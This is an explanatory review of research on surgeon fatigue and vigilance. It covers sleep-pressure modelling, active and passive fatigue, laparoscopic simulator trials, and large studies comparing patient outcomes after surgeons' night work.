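# Surgeon Fatigue and Sustained Attention in Long Operations

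## What do fatigue and sustained attention mean for a surgeon?

Surgeon fatigue is the tiredness that builds up through lost sleep, night work and long hours of operating, together with any loss of skill, attention or judgement that comes with it. Sustained attention, or vigilance, is the ability to stay focused and alert to outside events over a long period. Surgeons need it because an operation can last most of a working day and because emergencies can require them to operate at night. Whether fatigue in surgeons harms patients is disputed. Reijmerink, van der Laan and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed 134 studies in *Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome* and described the effect on surgical performance as still controversial.

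### A nine-hour operation

Some cancers spread across the peritoneum, the thin membrane that lines the abdomen and covers its organs. One treatment is cytoreductive surgery with heated chemotherapy. The surgeon cuts away all visible tumour, and the team then circulates a hot solution of chemotherapy drugs through the abdomen to kill what remains. *Repeat cytoreductive surgery with or without intraperitoneal chemotherapy* gives a mean duration of 533 minutes, nearly nine hours, for 360 patients who had the procedure once. *Early postoperative morbidity and short-term outcomes after cytoreductive surgery and HIPEC* gives an average of 430 minutes for a series of 17 patients.

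Most of that time is manual work. *Cytoreduction and Hyperthermic Intraperitoneal Chemotherapy for Pseudomyxoma Peritonei of Appendiceal Origin* reports on 50 patients. Surgeons stripped the peritoneum from the pelvis in 86% of cases and from the underside of the diaphragm in 82%. They removed the omentum, a fold of fatty tissue that hangs in front of the bowel, in 84%, and made up to three joins in the bowel.

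The decisions are fewer, and some of the most important come late in the operation. The same surgeons withheld the heated chemotherapy from three patients because deposits larger than 2.5 millimetres remained. After hours of dissection, a surgeon had to judge that the disease on the small bowel and its attachments could not be removed safely. In a third of patients, they also chose to bring a loop of bowel to the skin to protect a join while it healed.

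The surgeon then waits during the heated perfusion, which generally lasts 60 or 90 minutes, according to *Hyperthermic Intraperitoneal Chemotherapy in the Management of Gastric Cancer*. There is little to do by hand, but the perfusion still needs watching. One team in that review had to cut it short in half of its cases because the patient's core temperature rose too far. For the 20 patients in *Increased Plasma Levels of Danger-Associated Molecular Patterns Are Associated With Immune Suppression*, removing the tumour took about 249 minutes and the perfusion 53, and another 137 minutes passed before the patient reached intensive care.

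### Four causes of fatigue

A surgeon can be tired eight hours into a long operation for several reasons. One is lost sleep, either from last night or over the whole of last week. Another is hours awake, the time since the surgeon last woke up. A third is the body clock, a rhythm of roughly 24 hours that makes the same person sleepier at 5 a.m. than at 10 p.m. The fourth is time on task, which is how long the surgeon has been doing the same thing without a break. Researchers try to separate these causes because they call for different remedies. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* treats the first three as separate predictors of attention, and the driving-simulator study *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day* separates time on task from sleep deprivation and the body clock.

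The two-process model of sleep regulation combines the first three. Borbély, who originated the model, recounts its history in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (2022). Process S is sleep pressure, which rises during waking and falls during sleep. Borbély tracked it through the slow electrical waves of deep sleep, which are stronger after a longer time awake and weaken exponentially through the night. Process C is the body clock, which runs regardless of how much a person has slept.

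In the two-process model, sleep pressure has an upper limit of 1. If a person wakes with pressure S₀, it rises to 1 − (1 − S₀)·e^(−t/18.2) after t hours awake. If they go to bed with pressure S₁, it falls to S₁·e^(−t/4.2) after t hours asleep. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) gives these time constants, in hours, for the 1984 version of the model. A person who loses sleep wakes with higher pressure, which then rises further with hours awake.

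Take a surgeon who normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. Tonight the phone rings at 2 a.m., after three hours of sleep. The surgeon operates until dawn and begins a scheduled operation at 8 a.m. The formulas put sleep pressure at about 0.32 when the phone rings and 0.51 at the start of the second operation. A colleague who slept through the night starts at 8 a.m. with about 0.22 and does not reach 0.51 until roughly 4:40 in the afternoon. In terms of sleep pressure, then, the surgeon on call begins the morning where a rested colleague is near the end of the working day. (With no sleep at all the figure at 8 a.m. would be 0.79.)

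The circadian clock adds to the emergency surgeon's disadvantage. Dijk puts the strongest circadian drive for wakefulness at about 10 p.m. and the weakest at 5 to 6 a.m., which falls during the emergency operation. By 8 a.m. the drive has begun to recover, and the surgeon may well feel better than at 5 a.m., although sleep pressure has kept rising. For the rested colleague at 4:40 p.m., the drive is increasing towards its evening peak.

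These figures illustrate the model and don't predict anyone's performance. Early versions of the model added the effects of the two processes together, but later experiments showed that the effects are not simply additive. In one experiment, volunteers lived on a "day" of nearly 43 hours, so they reached the same clock time after different numbers of hours awake, and took a test of matching digits to symbols. At 6 a.m. they did fairly well if they had been awake for five to ten hours and very badly after 20 to 25 hours. At 10 p.m., being awake for 25 hours lowered their scores only a little. The good 6 a.m. scores may not apply to the surgeon in the example, who had been awake for only four hours at that time but had spent just three hours in bed beforehand, compared with more than 14 for the volunteers.

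The model accounts less well for runs of short nights. Dijk reports that after seven nights with six hours in bed, the slow waves used as a measure of Process S had risen by only about 6%. Volunteers' daytime performance still worsened from day to day, and in such experiments some abilities took several days to recover. A surgeon at the end of a week of broken nights may therefore be more impaired than sleep pressure alone would suggest.

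The model does not include time on task, which interacts with sleep. Belhout, Poudevigne and colleagues (2026), in *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, followed 32 healthy volunteers through seven weeks of ordinary life. On certain Monday and Friday mornings, the volunteers took a 30-minute psychomotor vigilance test, which measures reaction time to randomly timed signals. On Mondays, reactions slowed over the half hour in all groups. On Fridays, volunteers who slept about six hours on weeknights and did not nap slowed significantly between the first and last ten minutes, but well-rested controls and short sleepers who napped did not. All the groups got up at about the same time, so hours awake cannot explain the difference.

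The short sleepers matched the controls in the first ten minutes. This matters for surgery because a brief check at the start of the day would have missed the problem. However, the groups were small (13, 10 and 9 people) and based on people's own sleep habits, so something else about the short sleepers may account for part of the result.

### Doing and watching

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) defines vigilance as the ability to stay focused and alert to external stimuli over long periods, and treats sustained attention as a near synonym. A surgeon can be awake without being vigilant, for example when absorbed in one patch of tissue and missing blood that is slowly collecting at the edge of the view. Detection also tends to get worse the longer a person keeps watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

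The kind of work that precedes a lapse also matters. *Active and passive fatigue states* (Desmond and Hancock, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of fatigue in drivers. Active fatigue comes from continuously adjusting one's movements to a task, as in steering through traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system that rarely or never requires a response, and it develops over hours of "doing what appears to be nothing at all". In the cancer operation, stripping the peritoneum is likely to cause active fatigue. Fatigue during the perfusion is closer to the passive kind, although an hour or so is short by that definition and other staff share the monitoring.

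Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013), in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, tested whether active and passive fatigue have different effects. To produce active fatigue, they had students keep correcting the steering against gusts of wind. To produce passive fatigue, they had students watch for a failure signal while the car drove itself. The gusts left students distressed but engaged in the task, while the self-driving car left them disengaged. In a second experiment, 168 students went on to drive manually for four minutes, during which a parked van pulled out in front of them. Only the students who had been monitoring automation were slow to brake and steer, and they were more likely to crash, although their ordinary lane-keeping was no worse. These were undergraduates after at most half an hour of automation, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about surgeons, but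 it is worth remembering that their routine control gave no sign of their slower response to a surprise.

It is less clear why monitoring tires people. One explanation is that it provides too little stimulation, so the mind wanders in search of more. Another is that it is hard work that uses up mental resources. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, suggest that the first explanation describes passive fatigue and the second active fatigue, with sleep-related fatigue as a third kind. They doubt that "resources" are a literal fuel, since the brain's total energy use hardly changes when a person takes up a task. They focus on drivers but say the same mechanisms may apply to other jobs, including anesthesia monitoring. If the distinction holds, lightening a surgeon's workload should relieve active fatigue but could cause passive fatigue.

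A surgical robot that performs part of an operation by itself takes over the movements that cause active fatigue and leaves the surgeon with the monitoring that causes passive fatigue. The surgeon must still notice when something goes wrong and take back control, possibly after a long stretch without problems.

### What tiredness spares and what effort hides

A tired surgeon can usually still tie a good knot. Reijmerink and colleagues attribute this to automatization, in which a movement repeated thousands of times comes to need little conscious control and so holds up when fatigue weakens that control. Decisions in a complex case never become automatic. Their review offers some support from simulator studies. Six studies measured both movement and thinking, and four of them found that both declined with fatigue. In three of those four, thinking declined more.

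The evidence that sleep loss impairs detection is stronger than the evidence that it impairs judgement. Sleep researchers find that dull, simple tasks suffer most, while an engaging problem seems to hold a tired person's attention for a while. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, sleep loss did not hurt executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their thinking, any more than it hurt sustained attention, and harder memory tasks suffered no more than easier versions. These results do not directly contradict the evidence that judgement suffers first, because laboratory memory tasks are very different from deciding whether a tumour can be removed. Judgement may suffer partly because detection does, since a surgeon cannot weigh a sign that went unnoticed.

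The errors of sleep-deprived people fit this reading. In *Effects of total sleep deprivation on divided attention performance*, 79% of errors on the main task were failures to respond to a signal. *Time-on-task decrement in vigilance is modulated by inter-individual vulnerability* explains that people can still perform at their best between lapses, even after many hours without sleep. A colleague who watches a tired surgeon for five minutes may therefore see flawless technique.

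Effort also hides fatigue. In the psychologist Robert Hockey's model of compensatory control, which Saxby and colleagues draw on, people facing prolonged demands can either try harder, which keeps up their performance but causes strain, or lower their goals and disengage. Most surgeons will presumably try harder when they have a patient on the table. Reijmerink and colleagues think this may be one reason fatigue shows up more often in simulator studies than in real operations, and they warn that sustained strain is associated with burnout.

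In *Sleep deprivation increases cognitive workload during simulated surgical tasks*, Tomasko, Pauli and colleagues (2011) trained 31 students to expert proficiency on a surgical simulator and randomly assigned them to a 24-hour call shift or a control group. The control group worked a normal day and had a full night's rest, according to Penn State Health News' *Physician lack of sleep*. Afterwards, the two groups did equally well on the practised tasks and learned a new one equally well, but the sleep-deprived students rated themselves sleepier and the work more mentally demanding. With 31 participants, the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, and the simulator exercises were shorter than a nine-hour operation.

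The drawback of the extra effort may appear only when something else demands attention. There is a hint of this in the divided-attention experiment, where volunteers doing two tasks at once responded more slowly when given a third, but only when they were sleep-deprived, at 21 and 23 hours after waking. Rested volunteers had capacity to spare. A tired surgeon who is concentrating hard to manage a routine dissection may have less attention left for a sudden bleed, though nobody in either experiment was operating on a patient.

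### What surgeons themselves blame

Surgeons regard fatigue as a cause of error. For *Analysis of Errors Reported by Surgeons at Three Teaching Hospitals*, Gawande, Zinner and colleagues (2003) confidentially interviewed 38 randomly selected surgeons in Massachusetts. The surgeons described 146 incidents in which an error had harmed a patient, and 13% of the incidents ended in death. They named "fatigue or excessive workload" as a contributing factor in 33% of the incidents, less often than inexperience or lack of competence (53%) and breakdowns in communication (43%). An incident could have several factors.

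Later writers have overinterpreted the 33% figure. Reijmerink and colleagues restate it as the share of intraoperative errors "attributable to excessive fatigue", but the original category also included workload, and about a third of the incidents involved no error during the operation. Most importantly, the figure is based on what the people involved believed afterwards. Gawande and colleagues describe their data as subjective incident reports and recommend using them to identify factors for further research.

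A share of incidents also means little without a comparison. Nobody asked the 38 surgeons how often they had been tired or overworked during operations that went well. Reijmerink and colleagues cite an estimate that surgeons can be fatigued for about half of their waking hours. If that were true of these surgeons, fatigue in a third of incidents would be no more than expected. The third could also be an underestimate, since surgeons who were compensating successfully for fatigue until the mistake might not have thought of themselves as tired. To find out how much harm fatigue does, researchers have to compare tired surgeons with rested ones doing the same work.

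## How does sleep loss change surgeons' performance on simulators?

On a simulator, a surgeon can repeat an identical task tired and rested with no patient at risk. Most of the experiments involve laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and watches them on a screen. Reviewers disagree about the results. *A systematic review of sleep deprivation and technical skill in surgery* (2020) covers 33 studies and puts the likely loss of technical performance at 11.9% to 32%. Reijmerink and colleagues found a decline in only 11 of 24 simulator studies. They left out studies of students. They also ignored completion times, because people who finish sooner may have learned the task or may be paying less attention to detail.

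### What simulators record

A box trainer is a box with a camera inside, in which surgeons use real instruments on physical objects, for example to move small objects between pegs, cut out a circle or tie a stitch. A virtual-reality simulator replaces the objects with computer graphics. Its software counts errors, whereas on a box trainer an observer often has to count them.

Completion time is the easiest measure to record but one of the hardest to interpret, because a slow surgeon may be struggling or taking care. Path length is the total distance the instrument tips travel, which the software calculates by adding the distances between successive recorded positions. A short path usually counts as efficient, but a hesitant surgeon can also produce one. Volume of motion is the space that encloses every recorded position of a tip, so a single stray movement can enlarge it a lot. Force sensors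 record the peak and average force while the surgeon is touching something. Too much force could tear living tissue, but a training object won't show this by bleeding. Errors, such as dropping an object, are the measure closest to patient harm, but they are rare in a task that lasts two or three minutes.

None of these measures shows whether a surgeon would choose the right place to cut or know when to call for help. Banfi, Coletto and colleagues (2019) add in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Surgeons Dexterity* that simulators leave out much of a surgeon's daily work, such as supervising patients outside the operating room.

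### The early experiments

In *Effect of sleep deprivation on surgeons' dexterity on laparoscopy simulator*, Taffinder, McManus and colleagues (1998) tested six residents. Banfi and colleagues report that the residents made 20% more errors and took 14% longer when sleep-deprived than after an undisturbed night. Taffinder and colleagues thought that sleep loss impaired the residents' performance by raising their stress, not by making them less alert.

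In *Laparoscopic performance after one night on call in a surgical department* (2001), Grantcharov, Bardram and colleagues tested 14 trainees during a normal working day and at 9:30 a.m. after a night on call with a median of 1.5 hours' sleep. The tired trainees were slower on five of six virtual-reality tasks. On the most complex task, their time rose from 18.2 to 23.8 seconds, their errors from 1.4 to 3.5 and their unnecessary movements from 6.1 to 8.2. Earlier research had found that this task reflected real operating skill best. However, the trainees were beginners, and at least half had never removed a gallbladder.

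A larger randomised trial found no such effect. In *The impact of sleep deprivation on product quality and procedure effectiveness* (Uchal, Tjugum and colleagues, 2005), 64 surgeons stitched a perforated ulcer in a foam stomach, half after 24 hours on duty and half after an eight-hour working day. The on-call group had slept 1.5 hours in the previous 24, and the day group 6.5. The on-call group took longer (381 seconds against 364.5) and had twice the accuracy error (1.0 millimetres against 0.5), but fewer of its repairs leaked (56% against 66%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

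That null result is weaker evidence than the trial's size suggests. Uchal and colleagues also gave the task to 64 nurses to check that their measures could distinguish skilled from unskilled performance. The surgeons were faster and more accurate, but leak rate and tissue damage did not distinguish the two groups. The leak test is therefore unlikely to detect the effect of tiredness on a surgeon's performance.

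These three experiments provide little evidence about how sleep loss affects thinking. Other researchers designed simulator exercises that required memory and attention, and scored cognitive errors separately from hand movements. After a night on call, thirty-seven residents made more cognitive errors on such exercises and did worse on the tasks that tested memory and attention. Their manual skill also declined when a task required both thought and dexterity.

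### The Dresden trial

In *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance* (2026), Bereuter, Fries and colleagues measured force and movement as well as time and errors. They recruited 20 surgeons with 1 to 18 years' experience and 55 medical students, whom they first trained to a set standard. Everyone did three box-trainer tasks (peg transfer, circle cutting, and a suture and knot) twice, once at about 1 to 2 a.m. and once on a morning at least 24 hours after any night shift. The researchers randomised the order of the sessions.

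The students stayed awake on a schedule that imitated a shift, with thousands of steps to walk, two online surgery exams and no caffeine. The surgeons were working a real shift that had begun at 10 a.m. An observer counted the errors without knowing which condition each person was in.

Force was the main outcome in the trial by Bereuter and colleagues, and sleep loss barely changed it. Peak force did not differ significantly on any task in either group. Average force fell slightly on one task in each group. For the surgeons, that task was peg transfer, where it fell from 0.71 to 0.65 newtons. The surgeons' times and movements changed much more. The table gives the surgeons' median results, rested first and sleep-deprived second, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

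| Measure | Peg transfer | Circle cutting | Suture and knot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 142 → 192* | 144 → 168* | 265 → 241 |
| Speed of dominant hand (cm/s) | 7.4 → 3.1* | 7.1 → 3.0* | 5.2 → 2.8* |
| Total path length (cm) | 1,458 → 1,275 | 1,073 → 731* | 1,503 → 970* |
| Peak force (newtons) | 2.4 → 2.3 | 2.4 → 3.0 | 2.8 → 2.5 |

The students' speed changed differently when they were sleep-deprived. Their non-dominant hand moved slightly more slowly on all three tasks, but they finished circle cutting sooner (173 seconds against 196). Neither group made significantly more errors at night.

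The surgeons' dominant-hand speed fell so much that the result calls for caution. On peg transfer, the volume this hand covered also fell about eightfold, from 81 to 10 cubic centimetres. The students showed no significant change, but even when they were rested, the middle half of their readings ranged from about 6 to 67 cubic centimetres. That is a very wide spread for people with the same training, and it may mean that the tracker sometimes recorded the dominant instrument differently. If this happened more in the surgeons' daytime sessions, it would account for much of the apparent change. Completion time is the more reliable result because it doesn't depend on the tracker.

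The finding on errors is weaker than it sounds. Bereuter and colleagues list McNemar's test among their methods for comparing the two conditions. If they applied the exact form of that test to whether each surgeon made an error, at least six surgeons would have had to err only when tired for the result to be significant, even if none erred only when rested. A real increase among 20 surgeons could easily fall short of that.

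The surgeons' sleep loss was also modest. They had been awake for a median of 17 hours, about as long as many people have been by bedtime, so the trial is better evidence of how surgeons perform at the end of a very long day than after a night without sleep.

Bereuter and colleagues also compared participants who felt very tired at night with those who felt less tired. The nine very tired surgeons had a higher peak force on peg transfer (2.7 newtons against 2.2), but the other five force comparisons among surgeons showed no significant difference. The very tired students used significantly more force on two of six measures. These comparisons are between different people, some of whom may press harder regardless of tiredness, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. A link between extreme tiredness and rough handling has not been established, but it is worth testing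 again.

### Is slowing down harm or compensation?

Bereuter and colleagues suggest that sleep-deprived people may change how they move to avoid mistakes. Taking longer without making more errors is consistent with this, since people can usually trade speed for accuracy. They note that earlier studies outside laparoscopy, including one of attending surgeons in real procedures, also found slower work without more errors.

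On peg transfer, the tired surgeons needed 35% more time to do no better than they had when rested, which suggests that fatigue had impaired them even if they compensated for it. A few extra minutes would probably do a patient little harm in a planned dissection, but a surgeon dealing with a torn artery can't choose to work more slowly.

Slowing down also doesn't always protect accuracy. The trainees Grantcharov and colleagues tested became slower and made more errors, so they lost more skill than the extra time could make up for. In *Effect of sleep deprivation on the performance*, Banfi and colleagues tested 35 residents on the same simulator before and after a night on call. The tired residents made more errors but took no longer, which suggests they didn't slow down enough.

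Banfi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one experienced surgeon joined arteries in 48 rats. The surgeon worked faster from session to session, but after sleep loss the joins leaked more and the overall rating was worse. The result may not generalise because it comes from only one surgeon, but it shows why a short operating time is poor evidence of good work.

Sleep loss may impair performance more on harder tasks. In *Does sleep deprivation alter virtual reality-based robotic surgical skills?*, Cumpanas, Ferician and colleagues (2019) tested 20 residents on a robotic surgery simulator before and after an overnight shift in which they slept 2.75 hours on average. The overall score fell from 82 to 79 on the easiest exercise and from 63 to 52 on the hardest, which involved passing a curved needle through a sponge. On the hardest exercise, collisions between instruments also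 rose from 2.4 to 8.4, and the average time rose from 254 to 299 seconds.

But the statistics in that study are hard to believe. The p-values for the significant differences all lie between 0.02 and 0.05, even though one difference is a three-point change in scores that varied by more than 20 points and another is a tripling of collisions, which varied by about one. *Can fatigue affect acquisition of new surgical skills* found no difference in residents' performance on a robotic simulator before and after call, but it had only 15 participants.

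In *Sleep Deprivation Adversely Impacts Resident Performance for Simulated Arthroscopy*, Baumann, Bulaid and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite pattern in ten orthopaedic residents who operated on a virtual shoulder joint. After a 24-hour shift, the residents took 153 seconds instead of 99 to collect stars in a game-like task, and they damaged more of the socket's cartilage. On a realistic operation, their overall score fell slightly, but they took no longer and did not damage significantly more cartilage. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the residents concentrated harder on the operation because it resembled real surgery. A demanding operation requires more skill, which may make sleep loss more harmful, but it is also more engaging, which may offset some of that harm.

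That extra concentration takes effort, and Tomasko and colleagues' sleep-deprived students also found the work more demanding. In *Can robotic assistance mitigate the negative impact of sleep deprivation*, participants who had slept badly reported more effort and frustration when they joined tiny vessels by hand, but felt just as successful.

In *A well-rested scalpel*, Le, Dadam and colleagues (2025) cite losses of 11% to 32% in technical performance on simulators to argue for at least six hours' sleep before planned operations. They attribute the range to the 2003 experiment with 35 residents, but it closely matches the figures in the 2020 review. The studies measure time, errors and movement in different ways, so their percentages have no common scale, and a 32% loss on a simulator does not mean 32% more complications.

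### Practice, time of day and tired baselines

Practice can hide the effect of sleep loss, because surgeons who take the rested test first have had more practice by the time they are tired. Banfi and colleagues describe a study that tested 38 surgeons on three consecutive mornings: before a night on call, after it and after a day's rest. Economy of movement was better after the night on call. Scores on an attention test rose from each morning to the next, as one would expect if the surgeons were still learning.

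Lehmann (2010) added a reference group of 13 medical students to detect improvement from practice. Banfi and colleagues report that the 17 residents in that study showed no significant loss of skill after a night with about 2.9 hours' sleep. Cumpanas and colleagues checked for practice effects by retesting their residents on two mornings separated by normal sleep. The residents' scores hardly changed, so practice probably didn't distort the comparison much.

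Randomising the order of sessions, as in Dresden, spreads the effect of practice evenly but doesn't separate sleep loss from time of day. The surgeons were tested rested in the morning and tired at night, so the difference between sessions reflects both hours awake and the body clock. If the body clock were the main cause, performance should be even worse just before dawn, near the clock's low point. Amirian, Andersen and colleagues, in *Laparoscopic Skills and Cognitive Function are not Affected in Surgeons*, tested 30 surgeons at 4 a.m. during a night shift and found that they performed no worse than at 8 a.m. before the shift. However, the morning test always came first, so practice may have offset some of the loss. Testing surgeons at the same hour on different mornings, as the study of 38 surgeons did, removes the effect of time of day.

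The "rested" surgeons in these experiments are often short of sleep themselves. The residents in the study by Baumann and colleagues had slept an average of 5.8 hours before their shift began. Trinity College Dublin's *Sleepy Surgeons* recorded surgeons' brain activity with electrodes to test how quickly they fell asleep. They fell asleep quickly even before a night on call, and more quickly after it. Comparing tired surgeons with slightly less tired ones tends to underestimate the effects of sleep loss.

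### Do attending surgeons cope better than trainees?

Experienced surgeons generally score higher on simulators, as De, Jones and colleagues found with both a box trainer and a virtual trainer in *Effects of sleep hours and fatigue on performance*. Higher scores alone don't show that experienced surgeons are more resistant to sleep loss, which would mean that their scores fall less after a bad night.

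In one experiment, attending surgeons made 25% fewer cognitive errors than residents after a night on call, while the two groups' manual skills declined equally. The researchers concluded that experience partly protects thinking from the effects of sleep loss. But the 25% gap was measured after call, and attending surgeons may make fewer cognitive errors even when rested. The Dublin study, which tested 20 consultants and trainees, suggests the opposite. According to Medical Independent's *Problem of sleep deprivation in surgeons highlighted in new study*, experience reduced the perceived effect of sleep loss on some aspects of technical performance but not on cognitive performance.

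Other comparisons show that experience gives a small advantage at most. In a study of 26 residents that Banfi and colleagues describe, sleep loss lengthened a camera task from 119 to 136 seconds for novices and from 103 to 112 for "experts", defined as residents who had done at least 20 laparoscopic procedures. Nine experienced gynecologists also performed worse after a night with less than three hours' sleep. In Dresden, the surgeons' performance changed more than the students', although the surgeons had been working a real shift. Experience made no significant difference among the surgeons. The 2020 review found no strong evidence that experience affects how well surgeons maintain technical skill after sleep loss.

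Experience may affect how tired surgeons feel more than how well they perform. Among the 38 surgeons tested on three mornings, senior residents rated themselves less sleepy after a night on call than junior residents did, although they had slept about as little.

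## Do patients fare worse when the surgeon worked the night before?

On average, patients don't seem to fare worse. In three large studies, they had about the same rates of death and complications whether or not their surgeon had worked the night before. This is good evidence about night work as hospitals currently manage it, but weaker evidence about sleep loss, because the researchers knew when the surgeons had worked and not how long they had slept.

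### Comparing surgeons with themselves

Surgeons who often work at night differ from those who seldom do. They may specialise in injuries or transplants, for example, and have sicker patients by day as well. If researchers compared the two groups, they could mistake these differences for an effect of tiredness. A within-surgeon study avoids this by comparing each surgeon's operations after night work with the same surgeon's operations on other days, so the surgeon's training and usual skill are the same in both.

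Researchers can match each operation after night work with similar operations by the same surgeon after a free night. They can also give every surgeon a separate baseline in a statistical model (a "surgeon fixed effect") and estimate how far results depart from it after night work. Neither method fully accounts for factors that change from day to day. For example, if surgeons pick easier cases after a bad night, both methods will underestimate any harm from night work.

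Adjusting for differences between cases can change the answer. In an American study of nearly half a million operations, death or a major complication was 4.06 percentage points more common when the surgeon had operated the night before, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Operating the day after performing surgery the previous night*. After the researchers accounted for the surgeon, the type of operation, and the patient's age and other illnesses, the difference was 0.02 points.

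### Three large studies

*Complications of Daytime Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies* (Vinden, Nash and colleagues, 2013) compared 2,031 planned keyhole gallbladder removals in Ontario, whose surgeons had also operated between midnight and 7 a.m. the night before, with 8,124 others by the same surgeons. The main outcome was conversion, in which the surgeon switches from keyhole to open surgery. Surgeons converted 46 operations after night work and 157 of the others, about 2% in each group. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.18 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.64), so the true odds of conversion could have been anywhere from 15% lower to 64% higher after night work. Accidental injuries were no more common after night work (0.7% against 0.9%), and deaths were too rare to compare.

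Conversion is also an ambiguous outcome. A tired surgeon might convert because the dissection is going badly, but converting can equally be the prudent decision, and a surgeon with impaired judgement might delay it for too long.

*Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (2015) covers 12 types of planned procedure in Ontario. They include knee and hip replacements, hysterectomies and spinal surgery, according to PBS's *Surgeons’ late night work doesn’t cause patients harm, study says*. The researchers paired 38,978 patients so that both patients in each pair had the same procedure by the same physician, but only one had it after the physician had treated other patients between midnight and 7 a.m. that day. Within 30 days, 22.2% of patients in the night-work group had died, returned to hospital or suffered a complication, compared with 22.4% of the others.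 The odds ratio was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.03). The result was similar for younger and older physicians and for academic and other hospitals.

The American study covered 498,234 daytime operations by 1,131 attending surgeons at 20 high-volume institutions between 2010 and 2020. In 13,098 of the operations (2.6%), the surgeon had also operated between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. the night before. The adjusted rate of death in hospital or major complications was 5.89% after night work and 5.87% otherwise. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.47 percentage points lower after night work to 0.51 points higher.

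Surgeons who had worked the night before finished slightly sooner, in 112.7 minutes instead of 117.4, whereas sleep-deprived surgeons often slow down on simulators. As 2 Minute Medicine points out, the researchers did not follow patients after discharge, so they would have missed complications that appeared at home.

### Night work and lost sleep

A surgeon who worked the night before may have finished at half past midnight and slept until seven, or may have operated until dawn. Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2009), in *Risks of complications by attending physicians after performing nighttime procedures*, tried to distinguish these cases. They studied 1,876 procedures by 86 surgeons and 134 obstetrician-gynecologists who had performed another procedure in the hospital during the previous night. They matched each procedure with up to five of the same type by the same physician on other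 days. Reviewers who did not know which group a patient was in then identified complications from medical records.

Complications followed 5.4% of procedures after night work and 4.9% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Rothschild and colleagues then calculated each physician's "sleep opportunity", the time between the end of the overnight procedure and the start of the first one the next day. The complication rate was 6.2% (82 of 1,317 procedures) when this time was six hours or less and 3.4% (19 of 559) when it was longer. The odds ratio was 1.72 (confidence interval 1.02 to 2.89).

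Press reports gave a larger figure, a 2.7-fold increase for surgical procedures alone (HealthLeaders Media, *Sleepy Surgeons Cause More Errors Than Well-Rested Docs*, 2009). MDedge's *Sleepy Attending Docs = More OR Complications* reports no significant increase in labor and delivery.

The gap between 6.2% after short sleep and 3.4% after longer sleep probably overstates the effect of short sleep. The 3.4% is well below the 4.9% on days without night work, and there is no obvious reason why physicians would do better after a night of work than after a night off. The longer-sleep group may have had easier cases or good luck. The short-sleep rate is about 28% higher than the 4.9%, but that comparison lacks the careful matching. Sleep opportunity is also only an upper limit on sleep, since physicians may have spent some of that time travelling or finishing paperwork.

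The sleep researcher Charles Czeisler, who worked on the study with Rothschild, criticised the larger Ontario study for not measuring sleep loss. *Surgeon Performance Unaffected by Fatigue from Overnight Work* (Emery, 2015) reports his objection that a physician who started a procedure at 6:30 a.m. would count as sleep-deprived even after a normal night's sleep. Nancy Baxter, one of the Ontario researchers, conceded that her team did not know how much sleep the physicians had lost. But the team also found no consistent sign of harm among physicians who did at least two procedures overnight and had presumably been awake for most of the night. Baxter suggested that the finding by Rothschild and colleagues might be due to chance, since it came from a single institution.

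In *Impact of sleep deficiency on surgical performance*, Quan, Landrigan and colleagues (2023) identify only one other patient-outcome study that assessed surgeons' sleep directly. It covered more than 4,000 heart operations and found no link between hours of sleep and complications.

### How well-rested surgeons can hide an effect

Czeisler's objection is about dilution. If many of the surgeons in the night-work group slept reasonably well, their normal results will mask worse results among those who did not. Suppose that a quarter of the group were badly short of sleep and that their patients' risk was 1.20 times the usual risk. If the other three quarters had normal results, the relative risk for the whole group would be:

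0.25 × 1.20 + 0.75 × 1.00 = 1.05

In the American study, a relative risk of 1.05 would have raised the rate of death or major complications from 5.87% to about 6.16%. This difference of 0.29 percentage points is well inside the study's confidence interval, which corresponds to relative risks between about 0.92 and 1.09. So even with half a million operations, the researchers could not have distinguished this effect from no effect. If only a quarter of the surgeons were affected, their patients' risk could have been up to 35% higher and the average would still have been within the interval.

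But dilution can hide an effect only up to a certain size. If the odds ratio of 1.72 from Rothschild and colleagues applied to a quarter of the American group and the rest had no added risk, the average odds ratio would be about 1.18, well outside the interval.

The American researchers also separately analyzed surgeons who had operated for six to eight hours of the night and can't have slept much before morning. Their patients' rate of death or major complications was 0.65 percentage points lower after those nights than on other days, with an interval from 2.27 points lower to 0.97 points higher. That interval narrowly excludes a 20% increase, which would be about 1.17 points. Dilution is therefore a poor explanation for the result in this group, and if sleep loss did have a large effect, something else must have offset it.

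The larger Ontario study has a narrower interval, which excludes an average relative risk of 1.05. But its choice of outcome could dilute the effect in a second way. More than a fifth of patients died, returned to hospital or had a complication, and many of those events may have had little to do with how well the surgeon operated. If only a third of them depended on the surgeon's performance, the 1.05 in the example would shrink to less than 1.02, which the study could not have ruled out.

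The figure of one quarter in this example is an assumption. In the study by Rothschild and colleagues, surgeons had six hours or less available for sleep before 70% of the procedures that followed night work, but this proportion will vary by specialty and hospital. Wearable sensors could provide better figures. In *What Happens on Call Doesn’t Stay on Call*, Coleman, Robinson and colleagues had 224 acute care surgeons wear trackers for six months to measure how overnight call in the hospital affected their sleep and burnout.

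### Cases that tired surgeons don't do

Some of the most tired surgeons may be missing from these studies because they postponed the operation or asked a colleague to do it. Others may have let a resident do more of the work. Baxter thought surgeons should consider cancelling cases if they were too tired, and suggested that the physicians Rothschild and colleagues studied may have had less freedom to change their schedules.

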